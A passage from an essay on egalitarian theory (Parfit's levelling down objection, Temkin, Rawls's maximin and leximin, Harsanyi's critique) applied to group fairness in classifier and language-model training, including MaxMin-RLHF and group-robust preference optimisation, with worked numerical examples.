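The critical value, 0.9, is A's share of the users, so smaller groups have less protection against levelling down. If B were the group with the better service, taking δ from each of its members would lower the average by only 0.1δ, and levelling down would count as an improvement once λ exceeded 0.1. A developer with λ = 0.4, just enough to bring the dial to equality, would therefore degrade B's service without benefiting anyone, but would never do the same to A. To rule out both, λ can't be more than 0.1, and then the dial stops at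 0.2, with B at 0.36.

Measuring inequality between users instead of between groups avoids this problem. Two users drawn at random come from different groups with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the average difference between them is 0.18 times the gap. Subtracting half of that from average welfare is the same as setting λ to 0.09. The result equals average welfare multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. With two groups, this λ is the product of their population shares, which is always smaller than either share, so the objective never rewards pure loss. But it doesn't help B much, since it sets the dial at 0.19, which gives B a welfare of 0.34.

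Critics have called the moderate view trivial, on the grounds that if equality never outweighs a harmless gain then it can't count for much. Parfit shows why that is a mistake with these options:

- everyone at 100;
- half at 100 and half at 200;
- half at 70 and half at 200.

A moderate has to prefer the second option to the first, but can think the third is worse than the first, even though the better-off gain more than three times what the worse-off lose. The penalty gives the options scores of 100, 150 − 100λ and 135 − 130λ, so this position corresponds to any λ between about 0.27 and 0.5. Parfit's explanation is that if nobody loses, inequality can increase a lot only if somebody gains a lot, so the benefit of the gains and the badness of the inequality grow roughly together.

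### Parfit's objection, step by step

Keeping λ low stops a developer from levelling down, but a telic egalitarian with a low λ still believes there is *something* to be said for it. Parfit's levelling down objection is aimed at that belief. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. According to telic egalitarians, inequality is in itself bad.
2. If something is in itself bad, its disappearance is in one way a change for the better, however it comes about.
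3. Inequality can disappear because the better-off lose what they have, while nobody gains.
4. So, on the telic view, such a loss would be in one way a change for the better.
5. But a change that harms some people and benefits nobody is not better in any way.
6. So inequality is not in itself bad.

Parfit's examples are a natural disaster that leaves the rich as poor as everyone else, and blinding the sighted without helping the blind. The objection is that equality doesn't provide even a weak, easily outweighed reason to blind anyone. So pluralists can't answer it by saying that they also care about other things and would never actually do it. In the chatbot case, with B stuck at 0.19, the objector thinks a developer has no egalitarian reason to give A worse answers.

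Step 3 assumes that inequality isn't itself bad for the people at the bottom. If it were, levelling down would benefit them. Parfit defends this assumption by asking whether it's bad for you that, unknown to you, some other people are better off, and whether your life would go better if those people had never existed. He thinks the answer is no on every plausible theory of well-being. The philosopher John Broome has a broader notion of well-being, on which unfairness can be bad for the person who suffers it, and on that view the argument fails at step 3.

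Step 5 could rest on intuition alone, or on the general principle that one outcome can't be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. Parfit calls this the person-affecting view. If it's true, there was nothing bad about the inequality, since it was bad for nobody, and so there is nothing good about removing it.

### Does a bad outcome have to be bad for somebody?

Larry Temkin is the best-known defender of telic egalitarianism. In *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003), he accepts step 4 and rejects step 5. He thinks that much of the objection's force comes from the person-affecting principle, which he calls "the Slogan", and that the Slogan is false.

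His main counterexample, which is about desert, compares a world where vicious sinners live better than saints with one where both get what they deserve. The saints are equally well off in the two worlds. Most people think the first world is worse in at least one respect. But it isn't worse for the saints, and it's better for the sinners, so the Slogan implies that it isn't worse in any respect.

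Parfit thinks the comparison between saints and sinners is too close to the point at issue, so he leaves out the saints and asks whether it would have been better if Hitler, unknown to anyone else, had suffered for what he did. Parfit rejects retribution because he doubts that anyone has the kind of free will it requires. "It wouldn't have been better for Hitler" seems like the wrong reason to reject it. If that reply isn't enough to refute retribution, it's unclear why it should be enough to refute egalitarianism.

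Nils Holtug and others have answered Temkin by retreating to a wider principle, which judges outcomes by how well the people in each one fare, without requiring that any particular person be better or worse off. This helps with choices that affect who will exist, where the Slogan gives bizarre results, but Temkin points out that it doesn't help with the case of the saints and sinners. Anyone who adds an exception for desert, as the philosopher Roger Crisp does, needs a reason not to add one for fairness too.

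Temkin thinks equality matters because it is a kind of fairness. He imagines that a few people stumble on rare berries that make them immortal, and that a child who has to die asks why her friend Katie doesn't. The berries make nobody worse off, but Temkin thinks the child is right that the situation is terribly unfair, and that it is bad to that extent. He isn't sure whether it would be worse overall for some people to have the berries than for nobody to. Similarly, he thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, though we shouldn't blind anyone.

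This seems to work against the Slogan but much less well against step 5. Someone can reject the Slogan because they believe in desert and still see nothing good in blinding the sighted. Parfit similarly says that the person-affecting view is less plausible than the levelling down objection and can't be used to strengthen it. He concludes that the objection has "great force" but isn't decisive. The berry case also mixes two complaints. Part of what upsets the child is surely that she would like a berry too, and destroying Katie's berry wouldn't help with that.

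For a developer, though, this disagreement matters much less than the philosophical literature might suggest. If B is stuck at 0.19, a moderate egalitarian thinks there is a reason to make the model worse for A, but that A's loss always outweighs it. Someone who accepts the objection thinks there is no such reason, but both would release the same model. The disagreement changes what a developer does only if equality can outweigh A's loss, as strong egalitarians believe, or if nothing but equality matters, as pure egalitarians believe.

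### Counting equality only when somebody gains

A natural repair is conditional egalitarianism, which holds that equality has value only when the more equal outcome is better for at least one person. This blocks step 4 because nobody gains from pure levelling down, so the extra equality has no value.

The repair has a problem that shows up with three models and λ = 1:

| Model | u_A | u_B | Average | Average minus gap |
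|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.910 | 0.110 |
| Y | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| Z | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.190 | 0.190 |

Y is more equal than X and slightly better for B, so equality counts, and Y wins 0.143 to 0.110. Z is more equal than Y and slightly better for A, so equality counts again, and Z wins 0.190 to 0.143. But Z isn't better than X for anyone, so equality doesn't count between those two, and X wins on average welfare, 0.910 to 0.190. Z therefore beats Y, Y beats X, and X beats Z, so a developer who followed the rule would always have a reason to replace whichever model it had just picked.

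The cycle depends on giving equality a lot of weight. If λ is low enough that levelling down is never an improvement overall, the condition never changes which of two models ranks higher, because a model that is worse for some and better for nobody ranks lower anyway. So conditional egalitarianism gives strong egalitarians cyclic rankings and leaves moderates' rankings unchanged. It does let moderates deny that levelling down is good in any respect, which was its purpose, but the denial is odd. Removing nearly all of a very large inequality by moving from X to Y supposedly has great value, yet that value would vanish completely without B's tiny gain of 0.01.

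### Equality as something people owe each other

Deontic egalitarians can avoid the objection more easily. They don't claim that inequality makes an outcome worse, so they don't have to say that removing it makes an outcome better. Parfit describes two forms their view could take. On the first, we have a reason to reduce inequality only when, and because, doing so benefits the worse-off. On the second, the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the level of others but no claim that others be brought down to theirs. In the dial example, group B could demand that the developer serve it better, but if the developer can't, B has no further complaint about how well A is doing.

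Deontic egalitarians avoid the levelling down objection, but they can't say that equality would be better in Parfit's Divided World, where half of humanity is at 100, the other half is at 200, and neither half knows about the other. Parfit's own alternative supports the judgment that equality would be better there and also avoids the objection, because it gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off in absolute terms.

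Deontic views that require only equal *treatment* don't avoid the levelling down objection so easily, because one can treat people equally by giving nobody anything. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) collects several examples from American court cases. When a court ordered the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court let the closure stand. In another case, a pregnant student sued because her school had kept her out of the National Honor Society. She won, and the school district responded by cancelling the ceremony and leaving the programme.

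The contempt the Jackson closure expressed seems to be the worst thing about it. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill (2008) argues that inequality is bad because of harms of this sort, since it stigmatizes people, lets some dominate others, weakens self-respect, encourages servility and damages relations between fellow citizens. He calls this view non-intrinsic egalitarianism. It is neither deontic, because it judges outcomes, nor telic, because it treats inequality as bad only on account of these harms.

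This makes step 3 of the objection a factual question. If taking something away from the better-off reduces stigma or domination, then somebody gains. The pool closure presumably made the stigma worse. With the dial, people who like short answers probably don't know that the developer traded their interests against somebody else's, and nobody looks down on them for it, so O'Neill's view gives little reason to object to the gap. Languages are a more serious case. Someone whose language works badly in software that everybody uses might well take that as a sign of their standing, but they would hardly feel more respected if the English version got worse.

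### What happens when software enforces parity

Levelling down has been a practical problem in machine learning for some time. Most research on algorithmic fairness concerns classifiers, which sort people into categories such as "approve" and "reject". Most of the standard fairness measures compare a rate between groups. Demographic parity requires that the same share of each group get a positive decision. Equal opportunity requires that each group have the same true positive rate, which is the share of people who get a positive decision among those who should.

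Mittelstadt and colleagues tested what happens when Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, enforces such measures. They took its introductory example, which trains decision trees on US census records (the Adult dataset) to predict whether a person has a high income. They ran the code once each for demographic parity, the true positive rate and the true negative rate. They raised the maximum depth of the trees from 4 to 10 so that the model would be flexible enough to treat men and women differently.

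In all three runs, the gap shrank from both ends. The rate rose for the group that had been behind and fell for the group that had been ahead, which was men for the first two measures and women for the third. A method from IBM's fairness toolkit, which reweights the training examples, produced the same pattern. (Mittelstadt and colleagues plot the rates for each group without tabulating them, so the finding is about the direction of the changes more than their size.)

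That alone doesn't prove levelling down, because on the dial, too, A's welfare unavoidably falls as B's rises. To test whether men had to lose for women to gain, Mittelstadt and colleagues used a method that adjusts the cutoff for a positive decision separately for each group, again on the Adult data. Ordinary demographic parity raised women's rate of positive decisions and lowered men's. Setting a minimum rate for each group, instead of requiring equal rates, raised women's rate to the same level without lowering men's, and overall accuracy was higher too. So at least some of the men's loss did not benefit women.

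This result calls for caution because it comes from the data used for fitting; the researchers found results on new data too noisy to show clearly. It also treats a positive decision as a benefit, but someone who gets a loan they can't repay may wish the bank had refused. Still, the comparison is the right one to make, and it's much more informative than the gap.

Parity methods do this because parity requires two rates to be equal but doesn't specify what they should be. Rejecting everyone satisfies demographic parity, and so does accepting everyone. Developers choose the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint, and accuracy falls least when the decisions changed are the least certain ones in both groups.

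Suppose two groups are the same size and closing the gap between them takes 20 changed decisions. Changing the least certain decision in each group lowers accuracy by 1 unit, changing the next lowers it by 2, and so on. Changing 20 decisions in the disadvantaged group lowers accuracy by 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 units, while changing 10 in each group lowers it by 55 + 55 = 110. The second plan therefore looks better to anyone who cares about accuracy and equality, although it takes positive decisions away from ten people in the advantaged group.

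The harm from such a trade is obvious in lung cancer screening, which Mittelstadt and colleagues use as an illustration. Suppose a system misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can start by marking more uncertain Black patients as high risk, which causes some unnecessary scans but catches more cancers. If a gap remains after this has gone as far as it reasonably can, the developer can still close it by marking some uncertain white patients as low risk. This leaves more white patients undiagnosed without diagnosing any more Black patients.

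Zietlow and colleagues (2022) found the worst results in image recognition, where most of the fairness methods they examined had equalized groups by lowering the average true positive rate for *every* group. This happened partly because none of the methods estimated error rates on examples held out from training. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, so every group's training error approaches zero and doesn't show which group the model will serve worse. The methods then seem to have reduced inequality mostly by making the networks worse in general.

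Fairness reports often give only the gap between groups, which can make levelling down easy to miss. A fall in the gap from 0.30 to 0.10 looks like progress whether the lower-scoring group gained 0.20 or the higher-scoring group lost 0.20.

### Parity as a test

One defence of parity doesn't assume that equality between groups is good in itself. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argue that people have misunderstood what parity measures are for. A theory of distributive justice sets out what each individual should get. Real systems always fall short of that, and the point of comparing groups is to see whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others, a pattern they call structural injustice.

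They give the example of a teacher marking students who all deserve a B. The teacher gives a C to everyone in one small group and a B to everyone else. Because the group is small, the overall spread of marks is narrow, and a check on individuals might miss the bias. Comparing the groups' averages reveals it at once. The reverse can also happen. If a bank clerk decides every loan by tossing a coin, many people who deserve a loan won't get one, but the approval rates of large groups will be about the same. So one needs to check both the individual results and the group averages.

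This is a good defence of measuring parity, and it means one should compare how far each group is from what the developer's ideal would give it. If that ideal is utilitarian, the dial should be at 0.1, and the gap of 0.80 is part of the ideal, so by this standard it isn't evidence of bias. But ordinary preference training can leave the dial at 0, which gives B 0.19 less than it should get and A 0.01 more. An egalitarian would reject the ideal itself, but that is a different argument from saying that training was biased.

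Hertweck and colleagues' argument is weaker as a defence of enforcing parity, because they concede that a developer who requires equal results from groups can still meet the requirement by making results worse for all of them. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that parity measures are useful warnings. Despite what their titles suggest, the two papers agree that a gap is a reason to investigate and that closing it does not prove anything has been fixed.

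### What levelling down would look like in a language model

None of these experiments involved a language model, so the rest of this section is inference from how the classifiers behaved and from the arithmetic of the penalty.

Levelling down would most likely make a model less useful to everyone in the same way. For example, a model might give good medical answers in English, worth 0.9, and mediocre ones in another language, worth 0.6. A developer who must show equal quality could train it to refuse all medical questions, or to reply in every language with a vague suggestion to see a doctor. If that reply is worth 0.4 in either language, the gap closes but both groups are worse off.

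Whether an objective rewards levelling down depends on how it treats the gap between groups. One option is to subtract λ times the gap from the average. If English speakers are 80% of users, ordinary answers average 0.84 with a gap of 0.3, so the vague reply, which scores 0.4 with no gap, beats them only if 0.84 − 0.3λ is less than 0.4, or λ is above about 1.47. Lowering the English answers to 0.6, level with the other language, beats them once λ is above 0.8. A strict rule that the gap must be zero is like an unlimited λ. If the other language can't improve, every way to satisfy that rule involves levelling down. A modest penalty is therefore much safer than a strict requirement, even though the requirement sounds like a stronger commitment to fairness.

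Levelling down is also easier for some gaps than for others. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that a classifier can selectively perform worse for one group only if it can distinguish the groups. A language model can always detect which language a prompt is in, so training could make its English worse without changing anything else. But it usually can't tell from a question whether the user likes short answers. When it can't, one setting has to serve both groups, as on the dial, and a change that hurts A is at least likely to help B.

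A developer could also make the gap appear to close without changing any answers. The zero of each group's reward model is arbitrary, so adding a constant to one group's scores can make the averages match. Large models can fit their training data very closely, so a gap that has disappeared from the training comparisons may remain for new users.

Deliberate levelling down might occasionally be justified as a temporary measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry, which put pressure on the state without favouring either group. They suggest that developers could likewise hold back a model that works well only for some people. A company that delayed a voice feature in English until it also worked in Swahili would make English speakers worse off for a while and give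 itself a strong commercial reason to finish the Swahili version. But this justification depends on Swahili speakers eventually benefiting, and they gain nothing if the company drops the feature.

A developer can test for accidental levelling down much as Mittelstadt and colleagues did. It would train one model with the gap penalty and another with the added condition that English scores may not fall, then compare the two on new prompts in the other languages. If the other languages do equally well in both, the first model made English worse without helping them. If they do better in the first, the loss to English speakers did help speakers of other languages, and the developer has to decide whether the gain justifies the loss.

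## Absolute priority for the worst-off group

A developer who wants to help group B, and sees no point in merely making group A worse off, can drop the gap from the objective and look only at how the worst-off group fares. This is maximin. With K groups, it tells the developer to

maximize min(u₁, u₂, …, u_K).

How well everyone else does makes no difference, and neither does the number of people in the worst-off group.

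On the dial, B is the worst-off group at every setting below 0.5, so raising x improves the minimum until the two welfare curves meet at x = 0.5. Beyond that point, A is the worst-off group, and raising x further lowers its welfare. The maximin setting is therefore 0.5, where both groups have a welfare of 0.75. Compared with the utilitarian setting of 0.1, each member of B gains 0.56 and each member of A loses 0.24. Because A has nine times as many members, average welfare falls from 0.91 to 0.75, and A loses almost four units of welfare in total for every unit B gains.

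Maximin would choose the same setting even if B were only 1% of users. The utilitarian rule would then put the dial at 0.01, for an average of 0.99, while maximin would still give everyone 0.75.

### Where maximin and leximin differ

Suppose again that B stays at 0.19 whatever the developer does. A model that gives A 0.99 and a model that gives A 0.19 both leave the worst-off group at 0.19, so maximin ranks them as equally good. Under maximin, levelling down is never an improvement, but it isn't a loss either.

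Leximin does, because it breaks ties by looking at the second worst-off group, then the third, and so on. With B at 0.19 in both models, it moves on to A and prefers 0.99. Three groups of equal size show what else it does:

| Model | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| R | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

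Maximin ranks P and Q equally. Leximin ranks Q above P because the middle group gets 0.10 more under Q, even though the best-off group gets 0.20 less. Both rules rank R last because its worst-off group gets 0.01 less than under P or Q.

Leximin is also very sensitive to small errors. If the worst-off group in Q had 0.3999 instead of 0.40, P would win. Leximin therefore violates Continuity, which requires that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better when everyone's welfare changes by a small enough amount. Real welfare scores contain error and almost never tie, so the later steps of leximin would hardly ever apply. A developer could treat scores within 0.01 of each other as equal, but then the ranking can become circular. Q may count as tied with P at the bottom, and R with Q, while R is clearly below P.

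### What Rawls's difference principle covers

Maximin owes much of its fame to the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition 1999), Rawls argues that social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged. This rule, which he calls the difference principle, applies only within a society that already secures equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

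The principle doesn't always demand equality. Suppose two groups both start at 0.5, and that spending more on A brings in revenue, some of which improves the model for B:

u_A = 0.5 + s and u_B = 0.5 + 0.4s − s².

B does best at s = 0.2, where it has 0.54 and A has 0.70. Rawls would accept that gap, because closing it would leave B worse off. Raising s above 0.2 helps A but hurts B, and he would call the resulting arrangement unjust. If A were 90% of users, a utilitarian would keep raising s until A reached 1 and B had dropped to 0.45. On the dial, A can never gain without B losing, so the difference principle recommends equality there.

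Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, discusses Rawls's later defence from reciprocity, which holds that the better-off should gain only in ways that also benefit the worse-off. Rawls measures those gains from an equal division of income and wealth. Measuring them from an existing unjust society would build in the bargaining power that past injustice created. If the dial starts at 0.5, any move towards A violates reciprocity. But a chatbot's middle setting is much less obviously a fair starting point than an equal division of wealth.

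Rawls's principle applies to what he calls the basic structure of society, such as the constitution, the legal system and the main economic institutions, because these shape people's prospects from birth. Training a chatbot is a very different task. Rawls warns that his principles may not work for private associations, and a company deciding how long its chatbot's answers should be looks like one.

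The difference principle measures people's shares of primary goods, not their satisfaction. *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* describes these goods as general means that all rational people are presumed to want, whatever their aims. The difference principle governs income and wealth, while the principles about liberty and opportunity govern most of the other primary goods. Measured by primary goods, a contented poor user is worse off than a frustrated rich one, and people who like short answers aren't a disadvantaged group.

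One could reply that a model is becoming part of the basic structure of society if people depend on it for schooling, legal advice and dealings with the state. This argument is fairly plausible when applied to whether the model works in someone's language, but not at all plausible when applied to the length of its answers.

Rawls thought the later steps of leximin would seldom matter. He argued that in a real society, a large benefit to the better-off can nearly always do something for the worst-off too. Benefits to different groups of users seem less closely linked in language models. A developer might be able to fix a fault in English answers without harming anyone or helping speakers of Fijian. Maximin gives no reason to make that fix while Fijian speakers remain worse off, so a developer needs leximin, or some weight on the average, more than Rawls did.

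### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues turned maximin into a training method, MaxMin-RLHF. They credit the idea to the "Egalitarian rule" in social choice theory, although in the terms used here it is maximin, since it attaches no value to equality. The method has two stages. The first sorts labellers into clusters:

1. Choose a number of clusters and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each labeller to the reward model that makes that labeller's recorded choices most probable.
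3. Refit each reward model to the choices of its own labellers, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.

This is a version of expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit a model when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. The second stage trains the language model:

1. Use each cluster's reward model to score the language model's current answers, and find the cluster with the lowest average.
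2. Update the language model to raise that cluster's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.
3. Repeat, since a different cluster may now be the worst off.

If a run began with the dial at x = 0.1, B would be worst off at each update, and x would rise until it passed 0.5. Then A would be worst off and the next update would lower x, so the dial would hover around 0.5. This assumes that scores from separate reward models are comparable, which ordinary fitting doesn't guarantee.

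The first experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. Of the simulated labellers, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive reviews. This was an easy case because the majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about sentiment, so the same review could largely satisfy both groups.

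For the larger experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to simulate the labellers, based on written descriptions of what each group liked. Each dataset mixed two groups, and the researchers set the number of clusters to two. After four rounds, the method had assigned every user to the correct group in all three datasets.

They also trained single reward models on mixtures with different ratios of majority to minority users. Accuracy for the minority fell from 0.704 at 1:1 to 0.488 at 2:1, 0.452 at 6:1 and 0.42 at 10:1. Guessing would score 0.5, so even at 2:1 the reward model did slightly worse than chance for the minority. Accuracy for the majority stayed near 0.72 in the unequal mixtures.

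The final test compared each trained model with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. These are the win rates on one dataset:

| Training | First group (majority) | Second group (minority) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Ordinary, 1:1 | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Ordinary, 2:1 | 55.6% | 48.9% |
| Ordinary, 6:1 | 58.1% | 46.7% |
| Ordinary, 10:1 | 56.0% | 45.0% |

Compared with ordinary training on data split 6:1 between the groups, MaxMin-RLHF raised the second group's win rate by 8.9 points and lowered the first group's by 0.3. But just balancing the data raised the second group's win rate by 5.9 points. Judged on this dataset alone, the other 3 points could easily be luck, since a win rate from 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points. MaxMin-RLHF beat balanced training for both groups on all three datasets, which is mildly encouraging, though all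 three tests used the same 50 prompts.

A bigger limitation is that the experiments hardly tested the trade-off that makes maximin controversial. On the other two datasets, the majority did better under MaxMin-RLHF than under ordinary training at 6:1. The experiments compared all of these models with the same starting model, which probably left room for everyone to improve. GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the experiments show that the method can serve simulated groups with clear, consistent tastes, which real groups may lack.

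### Training on the worst group's loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply a similar idea to DPO, so they need no separate reward models. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, which is also the abbreviation of an unrelated and much more widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization.) The DPO loss measures how badly the model predicts people's recorded choices. Ramesh and colleagues compute it for each group separately and minimize the largest:

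minimize max(L₁, L₂, …, L_K).

Training only on whichever group is currently worst off would be unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight for every group. Each time it draws a comparison from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then scales the model update by the group's weight. A correction for group size keeps small groups from falling behind just because the algorithm draws their comparisons less often.

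Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have steady losses of 0.9 and 0.5. With η = 0.1, after 20 rounds the first group has e^(0.1 × 20 × 0.4) ≈ 2.2 times the weight of the second, or 69% of the total. If the first group's loss then falls below the second's, the weights start to move back.

This method includes a label for the user's group in the prompt, so the model can learn to answer each group differently, whereas the dial applies one setting to everyone. Trade-offs between groups then come mainly from the model's limited capacity to learn.

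In experiments with synthetic data, the method achieved a lower worst-group loss than either ordinary DPO or a version of DPO that gave more weight to comparisons from smaller groups. The reweighted version came fairly close when the groups differed only in size, but the method's advantage was larger when one group's preferences were also harder to learn.

The real-data experiment used answers to international opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and Gemma-2B, a small open model. Ramesh and colleagues used a variant with a squared loss, IPO, which is less prone to overfitting than DPO. Over five runs, their method improved both the loss and the accuracy of the worst-performing country and narrowed the differences between countries. It did so by shifting weight to the two countries on which the model had started out worst. (They report these results as graphs, so the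 direction is clearer than the size.)

The survey experiment also shows that protecting a group from being outvoted by other groups can still neglect people inside it. For each question, Ramesh and colleagues treated a country's most popular answer as its preference. If 40% of Nigerians chose that answer and 60% were split among the others, training still pushed the model towards the answer chosen by the 40%.

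### Mixing the worst case with the average

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing the worst group's loss can be too conservative and make average performance worse. Their remedy is a parameter χ between 0 and 1:

minimize (1 − χ) × (weighted average loss) + χ × (worst group's loss).

At χ = 0 only the average counts and at χ = 1 only the worst group does. We can apply the same mixture to welfare on the dial, with each group's share of users as its weight in the average. As long as B is the worst-off group, the objective's slope is 0.2 + 1.8χ − 2x, so the best setting is

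x = 0.1 + 0.9χ,

up to x = 0.5.

| χ | x | u_A | u_B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 0.44 or more | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The mixture reaches the maximin result on the dial at χ ≈ 0.44, so a developer who chose χ = 0.5 as a compromise would still get the maximin result.

The mixture is equivalent to subtracting a gap penalty with λ = 0.9χ when B is worse off and λ = 0.1χ when A is. For any χ below 1, both values stay below the level at which a gap penalty rewards harming the better-off group without helping the other, so such harm always lowers the objective. This makes the mixture safer than an ordinary gap penalty, which uses the same λ whichever group is better off.

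The weights in the average matter as much as χ. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ for future work and suggest that the weights can be equal for all groups. On the dial, equal weights already put x at 0.5, so χ has no effect.

### A high loss doesn't always mean bad service

Using training loss to identify the worst-off group has a more basic problem. When people's choices are hard to predict, the loss is high no matter how well the model serves them.

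Suppose one group hardly cares and picks the first of two answers 60% of the time. Even if the model predicts exactly 60%, the usual logarithmic loss is 0.67. A second group cares a lot and picks the first answer 95% of the time, but the model predicts 60% for it too, which gives a loss of 0.53. A method that minimizes the largest loss would therefore concentrate on the first group, whose loss can't fall any further, and neglect the second, whose loss could fall to 0.20.

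Ramesh and colleagues recognize that some groups' preferences are harder to learn than others', and they vary this difficulty in their synthetic experiments. Prioritizing the group with the highest loss makes sense for predicting every group as well as possible, but much less sense for finding the people whom a model treats worst. A group may have a high loss because its members are indifferent, its labellers were in a hurry, or it contains two camps with opposite tastes.

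One fix is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that any model could achieve for that group. In the example, this leaves an excess loss of 0 for the first group and 0.33 for the second, so the method would correctly help the second group. But estimating the lowest achievable loss requires training a good model for each group on its own data, which is hardest for the small groups that most need protection.

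MaxMin-RLHF has a related problem, because inconsistent choices shrink the fitted rewards. On the dial, suppose B's labellers are only a quarter as consistent as A's, so that B's reward model gives 0.25u_B instead of u_B. Maximin then equalizes u_A and 0.25u_B, which puts the dial at 0.87, where B's true welfare is 0.98 and A's is 0.25. This makes A, with nine-tenths of the users, the worst-off group, even though the two groups' fitted rewards are equal.

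### What later work has found

Later research offers stronger evidence for the problem than for the proposed solution. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) again finds that averaging preferences systematically serves minority groups worse, and it recommends keeping the differences between groups when learning rewards. Like the earlier experiments, it uses controlled data and fixed clusters, and it changes only the reward-learning stage, so it doesn't show what would happen in a deployed model.

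The theoretical guarantees are also weaker than they look. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) connects MaxMin-RLHF to Blackwell's theory of games in which a player receives several payoffs at once. That theory offers a procedure for steering the payoffs towards a target set, but the set must be convex and the player must find an exact best response at each step. Training a neural network satisfies neither condition. The paper describes MaxMin-RLHF as a research formulation that widely deployed systems don't use.

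*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits MaxMin-RLHF and several rival methods with making the aggregation rule more explicit, but cautions that not all of this work is settled practice. Being explicit is an advantage over ordinary RLHF, where nobody chose the rule, and it also makes the rule's flaws easier to see.

### The objection from extreme trade-offs

The main objection to maximin and leximin is that they let a trivial loss to the worst-off outweigh any gain to any number of other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on prioritarianism gives the example of Darsh, who has a serious chronic illness and also gets occasional tension headaches. A large group of people have the same illness without the headaches. A pill could either keep Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone in the group. Darsh is the worst off, so leximin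 requires giving him the pill, even if the group contains thousands of people and is only very slightly better off than he is.

The same thing could happen with a language model. Suppose 0.1% of users speak a language in which the model gives them a welfare of 0.30. Under maximin, the developer should spend half the training budget on that language if doing so would raise their welfare to 0.31, even if it would lower everyone else's from 0.90 to 0.60.

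The economist John Harsanyi made the classic attack on maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He begins with someone in New York who has to choose between a dull job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash, so a person who always avoids the worst possible outcome has to stay in New York. This is a good argument against maximin as a rule for individual choices under uncertainty. However, Rawls insists in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that this rule is very different from his criterion of justice, and that his reasons for the criterion don't depend on the rule.

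Harsanyi's moral examples are harder to dismiss, though they aren't equally good. In one example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But maximin compares outcomes, and whoever goes without the drug dies now. If we count only life from now on, the worst-off person does equally badly either way, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of the healthy patient.

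Harsanyi's next example avoids this problem. A society can use its spare resources either to teach advanced mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for it, or to give a severely disabled person training that might teach them to tie their shoelaces. The disabled person is worse off in both outcomes, so maximin requires the training. Maximin still requires it when Harsanyi changes the example so that the training helps even less and takes so many resources that many people have to go without higher education.

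Rawls anticipated this kind of objection. In *A Theory of Justice* he admits it seems extraordinary that the justice of giving the better-off a billion dollars could depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replies that real societies don't face such choices, because nobody can adjust people's prospects at will. In a society with equal liberties and careers open to all, policies that greatly benefit one class tend to benefit the others too.

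Whether or not that answer works for societies, it's a poor defence of maximin for AI developers. A training budget is quite close to the kind of resource that Rawls says doesn't exist, because a developer can move data, labelling and computing power from one group to another in almost any proportion. Where progress in a language has become slow and expensive, a developer could realistically choose a tiny gain for that language's speakers and a large loss for everyone else.

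In his 1974 paper, Rawls replied to Harsanyi that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for basic institutions and not for how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi answered that he could enlarge his examples to cover a whole country's medical or education budget, and asked how many people must be affected before different moral principles apply. This seems right, but Rawls's distinction has more to do with the kind of institution than with the number of people it affects. If maximin applies only to basic institutions, Rawls gives no support to a developer who wants to use it for a chatbot.

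Rawls also argues that sacrificing one person's interests because others would gain more treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi answers that we treat people as means when we use their bodies, abilities or perhaps property, and that somebody who doesn't get a scarce resource isn't being used. He adds that if losing out counted as being used, maximin would be worse, since it overrides people's most important interests for someone else's trivial ones. On the dial, A could make Rawls's complaint about 0.5 as easily as B could about 0.1.

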